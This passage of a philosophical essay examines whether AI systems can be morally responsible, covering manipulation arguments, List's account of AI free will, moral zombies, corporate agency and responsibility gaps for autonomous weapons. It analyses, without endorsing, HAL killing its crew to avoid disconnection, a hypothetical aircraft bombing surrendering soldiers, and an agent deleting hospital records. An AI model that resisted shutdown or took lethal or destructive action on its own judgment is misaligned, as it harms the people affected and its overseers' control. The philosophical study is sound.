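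HAL passes part of this test easily. It would presumably not have killed anyone if the astronauts had decided to leave it connected, so it is responsive to threats against itself and the mission. But if mission control had radioed that the sleeping men knew nothing of Dave and Frank's plan, an agent receptive to moral reasons would have seen this as a reason to spare them. If HAL could see it only as information on how many obstacles remained, it would be receptive to practical reasons but not to moral ones. Fischer and Ravizza would not hold such an agent responsible, and they say the same about some psychopaths.

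The film leaves unclear whether HAL has moral insight. Near the end, HAL admits that it has made some very poor decisions, which sounds like such insight. However, it says so while Dave is on his way to disconnect it, and immediately promises that its work will return to normal.

The other half of guidance control is ownership. Fischer and Ravizza say that people make a mechanism their own by *taking responsibility* for it, which usually happens as they grow up. A girl, for example, learns that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly be angry or grateful because of them. She must come to see herself this way because of the evidence, not because somebody implanted the idea. HAL takes pride in the reliability of 9000-series computers and blames the antenna mix-up on human error, so it at least has views about who deserves credit and blame, although we don't know how it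 got them.

Oddly, the ownership requirement seems to let a man escape blame by adopting a philosophical theory. If he sincerely believes that nobody is ever responsible for anything, he doesn't see himself as a fair target for anger. But the requirement also lets Fischer and Ravizza say that responsibility may depend on an agent's history, which Frankfurt can't say.

### Beth, Ernie and Plum

The philosopher Alfred Mele describes two colleagues, Ann and Beth. Ann loves hard work. Beth does less of it because she enjoys many other things. Their dean can't persuade Beth to change, so he has scientists secretly give her Ann's values. Beth is surprised to find that she now loves hard work, but fully approves. If Ann is responsible for how she lives and the two women now have the same psychology, it seems to follow that Beth is responsible too. Mele thinks she isn't, because of how she came to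 have her values.

HAL isn't quite like Beth, though, since nobody replaced the values it had before. A better comparison is Mele's *zygote argument*. Diana knows the laws of nature and the complete state of a deterministic universe. She assembles a zygote so that thirty years later the man it becomes, Ernie, will think carefully about a certain action, judge it best and do it. In another version, she plans everything he will ever do. Ernie reasons as well as anyone and never had other values for Diana to override. If he still isn't responsible, then either he differs in some relevant way from people in the same universe whose zygotes formed in the usual way, or nobody in that universe is responsible.

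Derk Pereboom reaches the same conclusion through four cases. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He isn't acting on an irresistible urge, and he can adjust his behaviour for moral reasons in other situations.

1. Neuroscientists directly manipulate his reasoning when he decides to kill her.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly in situations like this one.
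3. His family and community trained him strictly to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. He had an ordinary childhood, but the past and the laws of nature determine everything he does.

Pereboom thinks that Plum clearly isn't responsible in the first case and that no step makes a big enough difference to make him responsible. For instance, it shouldn't matter whether the murder happens a few seconds or forty years after the programming. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the last case either, so nobody is responsible for actions determined by factors beyond their control.

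Compatibilists can reply in two ways. In a *hard-line reply*, they accept that the programmed agent is responsible. Frankfurt did this, holding that a manipulator could create a morally free agent. Gary Watson also finds it hard to see why a purposeful cause should take away control if a natural cause with the same effect doesn't. In a *soft-line reply*, compatibilists deny that the programmed agent is responsible but point to a difference between it and ordinary people, usually in its history. The table shows what each view implies in a deterministic world.

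| | Beth, whose values someone replaced | Ernie, designed from the start | A person with an ordinary history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt and Watson | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
| Fischer | Not responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
| Hakli and Mäkelä | Not responsible | Not responsible | Responsible |
| Pereboom | Not responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible |

Fischer distinguishes Beth from Ernie because the scientists bypassed the values and ways of thinking that Beth already had. Ernie had none for Diana to bypass, so the way he reasons can become his own as he grows up. If Fischer is right, a manufactured agent is in a better position to be morally responsible than a brainwashed one.

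### From Ernie to robots

Benjamin Matheson applied the hard-line reply to machines in "Manipulation, Moral Responsibility and Machines" (2012). He argued that a programmed agent that meets the compatibilist conditions is responsible, so a sufficiently complex machine could be too. He claimed that people think otherwise only if they imagine that the programming overrides a soul. This explanation seems too quick. Beth had a life that she valued, so we can think that the scientists wronged her and took something from her without supposing that she has a soul.

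Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, take the opposite view. They argue that no robot, existing or possible, can have the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires, because robots are products of engineering. A robot's goals and values come from its engineers, they say, and so are not authentically its own. They are compatibilists, so they don't object to the robot's actions being determined.

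Accepting arguments of this sort can easily lead us to excuse everyone, which was Sullins's point about the robot PERI. If HAL isn't responsible because it didn't choose its values, then neither are people, since no child chooses her first values and she uses those to choose any later ones. Other agents gave HAL its values on purpose, but parents who bring up their daughter to be honest are also trying to give her a value, and we don't say that her honesty is really theirs.

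Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, thinks that Hakli and Mäkelä haven't solved this problem, because they don't explain what separates a designed agent from an ordinary person. His explanation uses Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias's idea of a *causal source*, which is the cause with the strongest and most reliable connection to an action. If you drive home from work, the source is normally your decision, since you would have gone elsewhere if you had decided to, and the same decision would have got you home in most kinds of traffic. If a kidnapper was going to take you home whatever you decided, he is the source.

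An outside causal source doesn't always remove responsibility, as Hannah Tierney and David Glick showed with the example of a distracted driver who crashes after hitting a pothole. In some versions of the case, the pothole is the causal source, but the driver is still to blame. So Gudmunsen limits his condition to the actions of other agents, and says you aren't responsible for an action if its causal source is something another agent did. Having parents doesn't remove a person's responsibility, because they decide to have a child but don't select her genes, and their influence on her isn't the source of most of what she does. Someone whom a cult has indoctrinated from birth may not be responsible for much of her behaviour. By this standard, most designed systems aren't responsible for what they do, including, he says, every artificial system that existed when he was writing.

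Gudmunsen accepts that Beth would still be autonomous if she had acquired Ann's values by passing through a natural electrical field, instead of from scientists. Now suppose that lightning strikes a ship's computer and happens to turn it into an exact copy of HAL, which then murders its crew for the same reasons. Under his condition, we would have to blame the accidental HAL and excuse the one that engineers built, though they think and act exactly alike. Dennett takes the opposite view in his discussion of HAL's past. He thinks that if programmers gave a being a completely invented life story, it would have the same moral standing as one that had really lived that life, provided the two had the same abilities and dispositions.

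Ernie may seem innocent partly because Diana seems so guilty, but one person's guilt doesn't have to reduce another's. A woman who hires a hitman is fully to blame for the murder, and so is the hitman. If HAL's engineers had designed it to kill the crew, they would be murderers, but it wouldn't follow that HAL was innocent. In the story, the engineers didn't want it to kill anyone.

Gudmunsen's condition may also exclude fewer machines than he thinks. To find the causal source of the killings, we have to ask what would have happened if things had been different. Perhaps HAL would have killed the crew after many different kinds of training if they had threatened to disconnect it, but with the same training would have spared them if it had judged the mission safe. Its judgment would then be more reliably connected to the killings than anything its engineers did. The same could be true of a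 language model, since its developers often can't predict what it will do from how they trained it. Gudmunsen's claim that designers generally remain the source when they use machine learning needs evidence about particular systems.

He has since become more optimistic. *Designing responsible agents* (2025) argues, against Hakli and Mäkelä, that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility, though they would be much harder to build under some theories than under others. That conclusion seems better than Hakli and Mäkelä's. HAL is less responsible if its training left it unable to question whether the mission mattered more than four lives, just as strict training can make a human less responsible. But if HAL could consider the question and gave the wrong answer, having been trained by engineers does little to excuse it.

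### Do AI agents already have free will?

In 2025 Frank Martela claimed that some agents built on language models already have what he calls functional free will. One of his examples is Voyager, which uses GPT-4 to play Minecraft. Voyager proposes tasks for itself, writes short programs to carry them out, and keeps the ones that work.

Martela relied on three conditions from the philosopher Christian List, who develops them into a framework for AI in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). List does not claim that any current system meets them.

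- *Intentional agency* means that the system acts in pursuit of goals, based on states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities* means that it has more than one course of action open to it.
- *Causal control* means that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. If you raise your hand to vote, you have causal control if you wouldn't have raised it without intending to vote "yes", and would still have raised it with that intention in slightly different circumstances.

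One objection is that a computer running a deterministic program never has more than one option. List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Suppose a man is looking at a menu. A complete description of his brain might imply that he will order the soup, but a description of him as hungry, fond of soup and not very keen on fish leaves both dishes open, and we explain people's choices at this second level. List thinks an AI system also has more than one option if we can best explain what it does by treating it as making choices.

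A coin in the air could also land either way if we describe it roughly enough, so this kind of openness isn't enough for free will. List can answer that the coin has no goals. He also won't attribute free will to a system if a simpler explanation works just as well. He therefore denies that a chess computer has free will, since we can describe it as following a fixed rule that leads from each position to the next. Dennett gave Deep Blue the credit for beating Kasparov, but he and List may not disagree, because Dennett didn't think Deep Blue was morally responsible.

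Many AI systems act only when prompted, so they may seem not to act on their own. List compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant part of the time. He also imagines a drone that patrols a coastline for long periods and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. A more serious worry is that language models may lack stable beliefs, since their answers are inconsistent. List treats this as a largely empirical question and mentions evidence that some models represent places and dates consistently in their internal states.

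HAL very probably meets all three of List's conditions for free will. It has goals, it considers what to do about the astronauts, and it wouldn't have killed them if it hadn't intended to. On List's view, that doesn't make it morally responsible, because free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. Great apes probably have free will in his sense, but they aren't morally responsible because they largely lack the capacity for moral thought.

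Guidance control is more demanding than List's causal control. List asks whether an agent's intentions make a difference to its actions. Fischer and Ravizza also ask whether reasons would make a difference to its intentions, and whether the process that leads to the action is the agent's own. Beth passes List's test because her new love of work explains why she stays late. Plum passes too, at least if the neuroscientists finished their work years ago. The unwilling addict is harder for List to explain. List says that people who act out of compulsion don't have free will, but the addict takes the drug because he intends to, and wouldn't take it otherwise. List would have to say that the addict had no real alternative, and it isn't obvious that this follows from how he counts alternatives.

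Voyager does fairly well on the practical part of guidance control. If it is hungry or a monster appears, it changes its plans sensibly. But suppose it is playing with other people and the nearest wood is the wall of somebody's house. A receptive agent would recognise that it shouldn't take the wall, even if the game allowed it and the owner was away. Playing Minecraft alone doesn't test whether Voyager would recognise this, just as playing chess gave Deep Blue no chance to behave badly. So even if Martela is right about Voyager's free will, we have no reason yet to blame it for anything.

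More recent models can often recognise moral reasons of this sort, at least when someone asks about them. Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Fernando Rudy-Hiller do not think the control condition rules out responsible machines. But a system that spares the wall when the owner says "please don't" and takes it when she says "I'd rather you didn't" is not responding to her reasons in an intelligible pattern. Researchers could look for such a pattern by changing one detail at a time, as in the tests of moral competence, but they would have to do so while the system was acting.

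Ownership may be harder to establish. When Claude claimed to have meant the word "bread" after Lindsey had planted the concept, this was a little like Beth approving of values that the scientists had given her. A company could train a model to accept blame for everything it does, or to say that it is only a tool, and we couldn't tell from either statement whether the model had taken responsibility in Fischer and Ravizza's sense. It would be more convincing if a system that had not been trained in what to say accepted blame when its own judgment had made the difference and rejected it when someone had tampered with that judgment.

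## The moral zombie and the corporation: is consciousness required?

A machine that accepted blame only when it should might still feel nothing. Suppose your neighbour is texting as he reverses out of his drive, and he runs over your dog. He goes white, cries, apologises, pays the vet and never texts in the car again. Then you learn that he has never had an experience of any kind. He felt no sadness when he cried and no hurt when you shouted at him. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, would call him a moral zombie, a creature that acts just as we do in moral matters but has no inner experience.

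In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an exact physical copy of a conscious person that experiences nothing. David Chalmers argued that if such a copy is possible, consciousness must be something beyond the physical world. Many philosophers deny that it is possible. The question of whether moral responsibility requires consciousness doesn't depend on who is right, because the zombie in that question only has to do what we do and could be made of silicon.

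He lacks *phenomenal consciousness*, meaning that he has no experiences. He still has what the philosopher Ned Block calls *access consciousness*, because the information in his head is available for reasoning, speech and action. He knows that the dog is dead and that he shouldn't have been texting. Hardly anyone thinks an agent could be responsible without access consciousness, so the dispute is about experience, especially *sentience*, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.

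The claim is that a being that never experiences anything can't be responsible for anything. It doesn't require a person to have some special experience whenever she does wrong, a requirement that would excuse the forgetful night guard.

### Why feeling might be necessary

Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, find two main arguments for this claim. One is that an agent needs feelings to make moral decisions competently, and the other is that praise and blame are meaningless if their target can't feel them. Véliz relies mainly on the first. Her argument goes roughly like this:

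1. A moral agent must be able to govern herself by her own values and respond to moral reasons.
2. A consideration is a reason for an agent only if it matters to her because she understands its moral significance.
3. Nothing matters to a being that can't feel.
4. Understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing from experience what pain is like.
5. Therefore a being that can't feel can't respond to moral reasons, and is not a moral agent.

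Suppose a woman is struggling with heavy shopping and a robot offers to carry it. On Véliz's view, the robot is following an instruction, and her aching arms are not a reason for it to help. It doesn't want to relieve her, and it doesn't know what aching arms feel like. Its "values" are items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights.

Some of Véliz's other examples are less convincing. An algorithm that finds poor people to target with adverts for worthless college courses can't wonder whether this is wrong, or quit its job, and a killer robot can't become a pacifist. These examples show that some machines are inflexible, but not that an unfeeling machine has to be. Your zombie neighbour could resign from an advertising firm on principle, because he does what people do, and people sometimes do that. Véliz accepts that he would appear to respond to reasons, but she thinks nothing would really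 move him. If you told him he was standing on your foot and it hurt, he would step off, but she doubts he would do it for the reason you gave.

The argument therefore depends on the claims that nothing matters to a being that can't feel and that understanding harm requires experience of pain. Véliz supports the first claim by appealing to David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act morally without help from the passions. But many modern followers of Hume define a desire as a state that combines with beliefs to produce action, and your neighbour has plenty of desires in that sense. Véliz needs the stronger claim that a desire has to be *felt* before anything can matter to the person who has it.

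She also predicts that unfeeling machines will go wrong in unfamiliar situations, because they follow rules that only approximate morality. A programmer who tells a machine not to make people cry has to add an exception for vaccinating children, and soon others. The worry was sensible for programs built from explicit rules. But language models can give the right answer about whether a nurse should vaccinate a crying child without anyone having written the exception. The prediction therefore looks weaker than it did in 2021, although the models still contradict themselves in ways that people don't.

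In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009), Kenneth Einar Himma makes the broader claim that only a conscious machine could be a moral agent. He starts from the idea that a moral agent is accountable for what it does, which requires that it can choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, picking out the facts that make a principle relevant, and applying the principle correctly in clear cases. Himma thinks each of these capacities presupposes consciousness.

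Himma supports this partly by claiming that praise and censure make sense only for beings that can feel pride or shame. But a swindler who has never felt ashamed may still deserve censure, although it does him no good. Himma could reply that the swindler is at least conscious. That is true, but it doesn't explain why consciousness matters if the shame that was supposed to explain its importance can be absent.

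The argument from shame also doesn't establish what he needs. If it works, it shows that an accountable agent must be conscious as well as have the capacities on the list. It doesn't show that anyone needs experience to notice that a gun is loaded, or to see that a rule against killing applies to firing it.

### Semler's unfeeling robot

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies by examining the capacities themselves. She imagines philosophers helping engineers to build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any capacity except consciousness, and she thinks they could succeed. Her standard for moral agency is higher than Floridi and Sanders's. The robot has to act for moral reasons and be capable of responsibility, which she thinks requires action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding.

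**Action.** Semler starts from the same standard account of action as Johnson, but argues that beliefs, desires and intentions don't have to involve experience. Her friend Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and acts on this belief by taking her passport to Zurich, but believing it doesn't feel like anything. Another friend wants a marker to write on a whiteboard, and she need not feel any longing for it.

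These unfelt states belong to people who feel many other things, and Searle thought this mattered. He held that an unconscious state is mental only if it is the kind of thing that could become conscious, as Kaitlyn's belief does when someone asks her about Switzerland. Nothing in the robot could become conscious. But Searle's principle is at least as controversial as the claim it would support, and most theories of belief don't include it. They define beliefs by how they represent the world, affect behaviour, or interact with other states. I think Semler is right about action, but this shows only that the robot is an agent in roughly the way a dog is.

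**Moral concepts.** A person who has never touched sandpaper can still have the concept of it if she knows that it is rough and what people use it for. Semler thinks pain is similar, because we have a concept of it that we apply to other people from the outside. The robot would lack only the knowledge of what pain is like. It would still know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad.

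Raffaele Rodogno argued that this leaves out too much. He compared an agent without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that tells her the colour of whatever she touches. She can say that a tomato is red, but she can't fully grasp why people find red exciting and blue restful. Semler answers that the woman still has the concept of red, and cites Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns anything when she first sees red, but they generally assume that she could already think about it.

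Many of them would add that Mary acquires a second concept of red when she leaves the room, one she could get only by seeing the colour. There may likewise be a concept of pain that only a sentient being can have. But to support Véliz, someone would have to show that responsibility requires such a concept. If Mary painted her landlord's door red after he had told her not to, never having seen the colour would hardly excuse her.

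Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into noticing morally relevant facts, treating them as reasons, and changing one's decision accordingly. Suppose taking the quicker of two routes home would injure a bystander. An agent has to notice this, count it against the quicker route, and take the other one. Feelings help people to do this, but the robot could recognise an injury from what people say, or from knowledge of the nervous system.

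Véliz had already argued that an agent has to feel the pull of a reason. But a paramedic at the end of a double shift may feel nothing as she cuts a driver out of his car. She still does it because he is hurt, and if he turned out to be unhurt, she would go to the next car. We would still say she was responding to reasons rather than following instructions. People also sometimes have to act against the pull they feel, as when a teacher fails an essay by a student she is fond of.

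The best answer on Véliz's behalf is that the paramedic knows why the driver matters because she has felt pain and pity in the past. The objection then becomes one about understanding.

### Can a zombie understand why it is wrong to hurt someone?

**Moral understanding** is the hardest of the four capacities to imagine without experience. Semler takes her account of it from Alison Hills, who describes it as a set of abilities. Suppose Anna tells Tom in confidence that she has had a miscarriage, and he tells the whole office. Someone who understands why this was wrong can follow an explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can conclude that Tom did wrong from the fact that Anna spoke in confidence, and can find the right explanation if she knows that he did wrong. She can also do both in a similar case, such as one in which Anna confides that she is bankrupt.

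A zombie could do all of this, and apparently so could a language model, at least in writing. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler argues that current models are not moral agents, because they lack mental states and have only minimal moral competence. But if understanding is a set of abilities, the case against the models has to rest on tests of those abilities, not on the models' lack of experience.

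One objection is that understanding requires empathy. Psychopaths are often good at working out what others feel but don't share the feeling, whereas many autistic people are said to have the opposite difficulty. Elisa Aaltola concluded that moral agency depends on sharing feelings. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that other problems with self-control may explain the difference. Véliz mentions that psychopaths who tolerate pain well tend to be more callous, which fits her own view better. This correlation suggests that people use their own pain to understand other people's, though it can't show that this is the only way.

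Véliz says that we need some sense of what pleasure and pain are, which Semler calls the "kernel" of experience, but that we needn't have suffered everything we can inflict. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour, for example. Semler objects that this kernel matters less than it seems to. Someone who has been sad doesn't thereby understand depression, and may insult a depressed friend by claiming to. We know that it is wrong to torment an octopus although we can't imagine being one. And a man shouldn't be able to excuse his treatment of women at work by saying that he has never been one.

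Everyone in these examples has felt something, so the examples don't test the kernel itself. Semler admits this, and says her claim is partly speculative because no being exists that has moral understanding but no experience. Some people, however, are born with a rare condition that prevents them from ever feeling physical pain. In *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested twelve of them. They recognised pain in other people's faces about as well as anyone else. But when they watched videos of accidents that showed no pain in anyone's face or voice, they rated the injuries as less painful than other viewers did. The patients with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings.

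Both sides can use this result. As Semler would expect, the patients learned a great deal about pain without feeling it. Their mistakes were about how much an injury hurts, and we could correct those by telling them. But the patients had other feelings, such as grief and fear, and the link with emotional empathy suggests that these feelings, which a zombie would lack, helped make up for not feeling pain.

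A zombie can't check for itself that pain is bad, so it has to rely on what we tell it. If we ask it why it shouldn't hurt people, it can say that pain is awful, but if we ask how it knows, it can only say that everyone who has felt pain agrees. A waiter born without taste or smell is in a similar position. He has learned that corked wine is nasty and that customers hate it. If he serves a corked bottle to a man he dislikes, he doesn't fully understand what he has done to the man's dinner, but he understands enough for us to blame him.

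A defender of the kernel will reply that the waiter knows what it is to find *something* unpleasant, so he has borrowed only part of his understanding, whereas a zombie would have to borrow all of it. I don't see why that difference should matter for answerability. We can ask your neighbour why he was texting, and he can see that his reason was a bad one. On Smith's view, moral responsibility requires nothing more. The difference does matter for accountability if Shoemaker is right that accountability requires a form of empathy. Semler concedes that her argument won't persuade anyone who puts emotion at the centre of responsibility.

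If Semler is right, a zombie would be the clearest example of a moral agent that is not a moral patient. You could blame your neighbour for the dog, but it would be hard to say how shouting at him unfairly could wrong him. In her thesis, Semler adds that being a moral agent doesn't qualify someone for every role in moral life, and that some roles should go only to agents with experiences. For example, we might want whoever sentences a thief to know what a year of someone's life is like.

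### The man in the mirror

Miguel Ángel Sebastián, with help from Fernando Rudy-Hiller on the responsibility literature, saw a different obstacle in 2021. He starts from the usual view that a responsible agent must be aware of what she is doing, whether it is right or wrong, what will follow from it, and what else she could do. He thinks access consciousness is enough for this awareness, and that a machine could represent an action's consequences, its alternatives and even its moral character. The difficulty is that the agent must also be aware that the action is *hers*.

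Suppose a man in a department store sees himself in a mirror and mistakes his reflection for another customer, whose rucksack is knocking wine glasses off a shelf. He looks round for someone to tell. He knows that a man is breaking glasses, that this is expensive, and that the man ought to take off his rucksack. But he doesn't take off his own, because he doesn't know that *he* is the man. Philosophers call the thought he lacks, "I am breaking the glasses", a *first-person* or *de se* representation. Until he has this thought, we can blame him at most for not looking behind him.

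No amount of ordinary information guarantees that an agent will have such thoughts. Sebastián adapts an example from David Lewis, in which two robots share a room. One names events aloud and the other beeps. Each knows every fact about the room that could be written in a book, including that R2D2 is the one beeping. Yet a robot could know all this without knowing which of the two it is. A name tag wouldn't help, because the robot would have to know that the tag was its own. Sebastián reads Parthemore and Whitby's requirement of self-awareness as a requirement that an agent have a concept of a thinking being who is in fact herself, and for this reason he thinks it isn't enough.

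This makes consciousness relevant again, because some philosophers think only experience can explain first-person thought. If you knew everything about the room, you would also know which person in it you were, presumably because you would be seeing it from a particular position. Others explain first-person thought without experience. Sebastián suggests that it grows out of self-maintenance, the way a living thing preserves the conditions for its own survival, and he sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do this. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that first-person thoughts are a special kind of thought.

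The most important detail in the shop example is that when the man realises his mistake, he stops looking for someone to tell and takes off the rucksack. We could test an AI agent similarly by letting it discover, in a log, that process 4471 is deleting a hospital's records, when the agent itself is process 4471. If it reported process 4471 to the administrator and carried on deleting, it would be like the man before he recognised himself. If it worked out that it was process 4471 and stopped, it would have at least the part of first-person thought that guides action. Someone could object that this isn't enough for responsibility because the agent had no experience of being itself, but they would need a further argument, and I don't know of a good one.

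### A company with no feelings

People already blame corporations, which have no experiences of their own. On 6 March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin, and the captain couldn't see them from the bridge. Captains had asked the company for warning lights, but managers had refused. The official inquiry found that "the disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom. A prosecution of the company for manslaughter failed in 1990 because the law then required proof that a senior individual was also guilty.

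Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss this disaster in *Group Agency* (2011), where they argue that a company can be responsible in its own right. They give three conditions for an agent to be fit to be held responsible:

- *Normative significance* means that it faces a choice between options that can be good or bad, or right or wrong.
- *Judgemental capacity* means that it has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge those options.
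- *Relevant control* means that it has the control it needs to choose between them.

None of these mentions experience. The ferry company's choice about the lights was significant because lives depended on it. The company had its captains' requests as evidence, and managers who could discuss them. It also had the money and authority to fit the lights. An employee would have had to do the work, but List and Pettit think the company can still be in control, because it can arrange for another employee to do it if the first doesn't.

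List and Pettit use a puzzle about voting to answer the worry that the company's judgement is only its directors' judgements added together. In an invented example, a board of three agrees to fit the lights if the danger is serious and the lights would work.

| | Is the danger serious? | Would the lights work? | Should we fit them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
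| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. A board that follows the majority on every question will have to explain why it refused to fit lights that it thought would work against a danger it thought serious. To avoid this, it could vote only on the first two questions and accept whatever conclusion follows from the answers. It would then decide to fit the lights, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. The company's judgement therefore depends on what its directors think, but can differ from what most of them think.

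Suppose a port installs an AI system to decide when ferries may leave. Its choices are significant for the same reason as the company's. It has relevant control if no ship can sail without its signal and it would have held the ship back had it judged the ship unsafe. Judgemental capacity is harder to establish. The system can detect through a sensor that the doors are open, but it must also be able to recognise that this is a reason not to sail, because people could drown. List and Pettit's conditions don't settle whether it could do that without experience, so we need Semler's argument, or one like it, to complete the case.

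The company seems to show that an agent could be morally responsible without being conscious, since a company feels nothing. Ordinary speech fits this, because Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found in 2008 that people will say a company wants or intends something, but not that it is feeling upset. List himself has argued that a company probably isn't conscious, because its members are much less closely connected than the parts of a brain.

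The usual reply is that a company's understanding depends on its members' minds. The ferry company understood what an open door could do only because its people did, and they knew from experience what fear and cold water are like. Partly for this reason, Semler doesn't rest her case on corporations. She wants to show that there could be a moral agent with no consciousness anywhere in it.

We can test the reply by replacing the directors, one at a time, with zombies that vote the same way. Suppose only Director C is left and the two zombies outvote her on everything that matters, so her experiences make no difference to what the company does. If the company is still responsible, it isn't because it borrows her mind. If it stopped being responsible when the zombies became the majority, then conscious members were essential, but we would still need to explain why, since the minutes of every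 meeting would have been the same.

Some philosophers would deny that the company was ever responsible. Manuel Velasquez has argued for decades that only a company's members can be, and Amy Sepinwall thinks a corporation can't deserve blame because it can't feel guilt. So the corporation is good evidence against a consciousness requirement only for people who already believe that companies deserve blame, as opposed to owing compensation. I am inclined to think the ferry company does deserve blame, though the ones I picture being ashamed are people, not the company.

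A language model doesn't borrow minds the way a corporation does, because the people who wrote its training text take no part in its decisions. Those people knew what it is like to be afraid of drowning, but they can't apply that knowledge to a new warning. A director who gets another letter from the captains can think again about what it would be like to be on the car deck.

### Are current models conscious?

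If responsibility requires consciousness, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives little reason to think that language models meet the requirement, but it doesn't prove that they fail it. What models say about their own experience is weak evidence, because they learned to talk about experience from people and developers then trained them in how to talk about themselves. Cameron Berg and colleagues reported in October 2025 that suppressing internal features associated with deception made one model more likely to claim that it had experiences. This is slight evidence that such claims aren't merely an act, but it doesn't show that they are true. Lindsey's work on injected thoughts, from the same year, concerns whether models have access to their internal states, not whether those states feel like anything. Researchers can instead compare a model's design with scientific theories of consciousness,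 but those theories are in doubt. In an experiment on 256 people that *Nature* published in 2025, supporters of two leading theories agreed in advance on what each predicted, and the results contradicted important predictions of both. In January 2026, Derek Shiller and colleagues at Rethink Priorities published the Digital Consciousness Model, which combines many theories instead of choosing one. They found that the evidence was against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively, and much less strongly than in simpler AI systems.

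## The autonomous weapon: can an agent be responsible if it cannot suffer punishment?

An agent that never feels anything can't suffer. Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that this alone would prevent it from being responsible, because nobody could punish it.

Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft flown by a sophisticated AI. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender. The AI knows what the soldiers are doing and what the bomb will do, and it hasn't malfunctioned or misread its orders. It also has a reason for the attack. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it wants to avenge other robots that the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

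Sparrow thinks it is wrong to fight with a weapon unless someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes. Otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. Their families are also entitled to know who was responsible and what his reasons were. (Sparrow later argued more directly that such weapons fail to express respect for enemy soldiers. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that widely accepted weapons are no different.)

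We could blame the programmers if they were careless. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, and it may have learned things from experience that they never taught it. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. We could instead blame the officer who sent the aircraft out. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place and is responsible if it does. But a shell doesn't choose where to land, and Sparrow thinks the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer. That leaves the aircraft, which can't suffer. Champagne and Tonkens (2013) sum up the dilemma in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*: it is irrational to blame the machine and unfair to blame anyone else. Sparrow concludes that nobody should use such weapons.

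The claim about unfairness depends on Sparrow's view that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This isn't true of people, since the woman who hires a hitman is also responsible for the killing. The officer in Sparrow's case may likewise be to blame for sending out a weapon he had reason to distrust. Sparrow's dilemma is more convincing if the officer had excellent reasons to trust the weapon.

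Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier. A commander can't fully control a ten-year-old with a rifle, but the child isn't a fit target for punishment. The comparison shows that an agent can make decisions without being responsible for them. But the child can suffer. Sparrow says the child lacks a full understanding of what he has done, so the example supports making understanding, rather than the capacity to suffer, a condition of responsibility. We also don't usually judge the commander less harshly because the child made some decisions for himself.

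### The responsibility gap and the retribution gap

Three years earlier, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias had described a more general problem. On his account, people usually divide responsibility for a machine according to its instructions. If you use a candle properly and burn down your house, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that learns disrupts this division because neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do. Matthias says there is a responsibility gap when nobody has enough control over a machine's action to be fairly held responsible for it.

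One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The lift has to learn by trial and error, so mistakes are an unavoidable part of its design. Its engineers might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually become as short as possible, but they couldn't use that proof to predict whether it will strand someone on a given day. In another example, an improved version of Sony's robot dog AIBO learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child while galloping.

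But people can have enough control to be responsible for an accident without being able to predict exactly what will happen. A woman who lets an aggressive dog off its lead can be responsible when it bites a child, even though she couldn't have known which one. Sony could have limited the robot's speed around children without foreseeing that it would gallop. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling a machine without proper warnings. The responsibility gap he describes is therefore probably narrower than his examples suggest, though it may remain in some cases where everyone took reasonable care.

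Peter Königs argues that responsibility gaps can occur without being a problem. Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that this makes no more sense than admitting that a calamity happened but denying that it was bad for anyone. The dispute is mostly about words, because Königs says that if a gap has to be a problem, then there are no gaps. The substantive question is whether something is missing when nobody is to blame. Nobody is to blame for a lightning strike, and we don't look for a culprit. The bombing of the soldiers seems different because it looks like a crime, but it is a crime only if the aircraft is the kind of agent that can commit one.

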